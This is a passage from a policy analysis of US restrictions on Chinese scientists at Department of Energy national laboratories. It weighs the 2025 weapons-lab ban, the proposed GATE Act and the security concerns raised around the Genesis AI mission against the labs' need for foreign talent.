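Strider's chief executive, Greg Levesque, told Federal News Network that the project grew out of a newspaper article about a "club" of former Los Alamos scientists in China. Searching for scientists who returned is a sensible way to learn who they are and what they do, but judging whether hiring them was a mistake also requires knowing how many Chinese scientists stayed in the United States and what they contributed. The 162 left over 35 years, fewer than five a year on average. The country could easily have gained overall if several hundred others stayed and strengthened American research, but the case for restrictions would be much stronger if nearly everyone went home.

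Politicians have made the findings sound worse. In a letter about the report, the Office of Representative Waltz (2022) wrote that the scientists had returned "to support the CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) and that China acquires civilian technologies illicitly. Many of the returnees did join government talent programs, but a postdoc whose contract is ending may also return because a Chinese university has offered a job.

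The 2025 ban also would not have prevented all of the report's cases. It would probably have kept He out, unless He had been a permanent resident, but it would not have stopped Zhao, whose Q clearance almost certainly means that Zhao was a US citizen. Since 2019 the Department of Energy has had a narrower rule that addresses some of the same risk by barring its scientists from foreign governments' talent programs. That rule applies regardless of citizenship, but it doesn't cover someone who joins a program only after leaving.

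### The same argument in 1999

The weapons laboratories faced a similar problem in 1999, after allegations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. That year, a National Academies committee published *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nation's Nuclear Weapons Laboratories*. The committee argued that the laboratories needed contact with outside scientists, including foreign ones, to do their secret work well and attract good staff, and that security should concentrate on the information that truly needs protection.

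That year, Congress required background reviews for visitors from sensitive countries. Lawmakers added the 2025 ban to the same section of law a quarter of a century later, so they must have concluded that the reviews were not enough.

In 2023 another National Academies committee reviewed the nuclear weapons program's need for supercomputers. It found that the laboratories were having serious trouble recruiting and keeping creative staff because of competition from industry, a shrinking supply of candidates and difficulty hiring from abroad. The laboratories face the same trade-off as in 1999, but both risks have grown. China is now a much stronger military and scientific rival, so training its scientists is riskier. The laboratories also no longer lead in AI, so they have more to lose by cutting themselves off from people who know the field.

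The government has not settled on an answer. *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026) reported that the administration now wants to attract and keep "top-tier global talent" in sciences important to national security. The administration's 2025 National Security Strategy had said that global talent "undercuts American workers".

### Are the rules spreading to open laboratories?

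The 2025 ban does not apply to Argonne, Oak Ridge, Berkeley or the department's other mainly open laboratories. Many Chinese scientists still work there. The news agency IANS reported in *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) that the department recorded about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs in fiscal 2025. Chinese nationals also used equipment such as X-ray sources more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. The same person may be counted more than once across these figures.

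Two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, gave these figures in a letter asking the department to reduce that access. They cited a Chinese law that they said requires citizens to help the intelligence services when asked. This is a fair concern, because the authorities can pressure even an honest scientist whose parents live in China. But a spy gains less from research that will soon appear in a journal, and the laboratories can already keep foreign staff away from export-controlled projects.

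Cotton and Lee want a broader ban. U.S. Congress' *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025), known as the GATE Act, would cover all the national laboratories and add Cuba to the list of countries. In June 2026, Democrats were blocking the bill in a Senate committee, according to the Office of Senator Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026). In August, Kredo's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) described a new bill with the same aim. The Senate Intelligence Committee had also proposed restrictions on all the department's laboratories in 2024, before Congress limited them to the weapons laboratories.

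The Genesis Mission has given supporters of a wider ban a new argument. In January 2026 Cotton, Lee and nine other senators urged the department to keep Chinese nationals out, citing the danger to American AI, according to *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), from Senator Cotton's office. MeriTalk reported that the senators wanted to protect the mission's research in particular. Their concern is understandable, since the mission is meant to put 17 laboratories on a common platform, where an intruder at an open laboratory might reach more than that laboratory's own files. As the department brings its open and classified work closer together, it becomes easier to argue that both need the same rules.

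Some Department of Energy rules already apply to open research across the department. Berkeley Lab's *Countries of Risk* follows the department in listing China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Belarus. MeriTalk reported in early 2025 that Paul Dabbar, a former head of science at the department, had recommended stricter controls on hiring, visits and meetings involving people from high-risk countries. He complained that the existing rules left too much to the judgment of officials and laboratory staff. A central rule would be more consistent, but people at the laboratory usually know better whether a project is sensitive.

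The laboratories' open research still involves many outside collaborators. Los Alamos researchers with LDRD money reported 1,952 outside collaborations over fiscal 2024 and 2025, including 395 with foreign scientists. At Livermore, 30% of LDRD projects paid a partner elsewhere, such as a university. Those universities can still employ Chinese students, who can improve a method that Livermore later uses.

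But the rules already put hybrids at a disadvantage compared with two separate organizations. A university that works with a secret laboratory can hire the best AI student it can find and let the laboratory read the papers. Los Alamos can't hire that student if the student is a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa, even for a project unrelated to weapons. If Congress passes the GATE Act, Argonne and Oak Ridge may have the same problem. They could lose some of the people in those 3,400 jobs and long assignments, depending on how many are permanent residents and whether the law exempts them.

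Restricting particular projects would do less damage than restricting whole sites. A laboratory could keep citizens of the listed countries away from export-controlled AI work and unreleased models while letting them study the weather or the structure of proteins. Someone would have to decide which projects were sensitive and check that these researchers stayed out of them, but the laboratories already employ staff to judge the sensitivity of every document they release.
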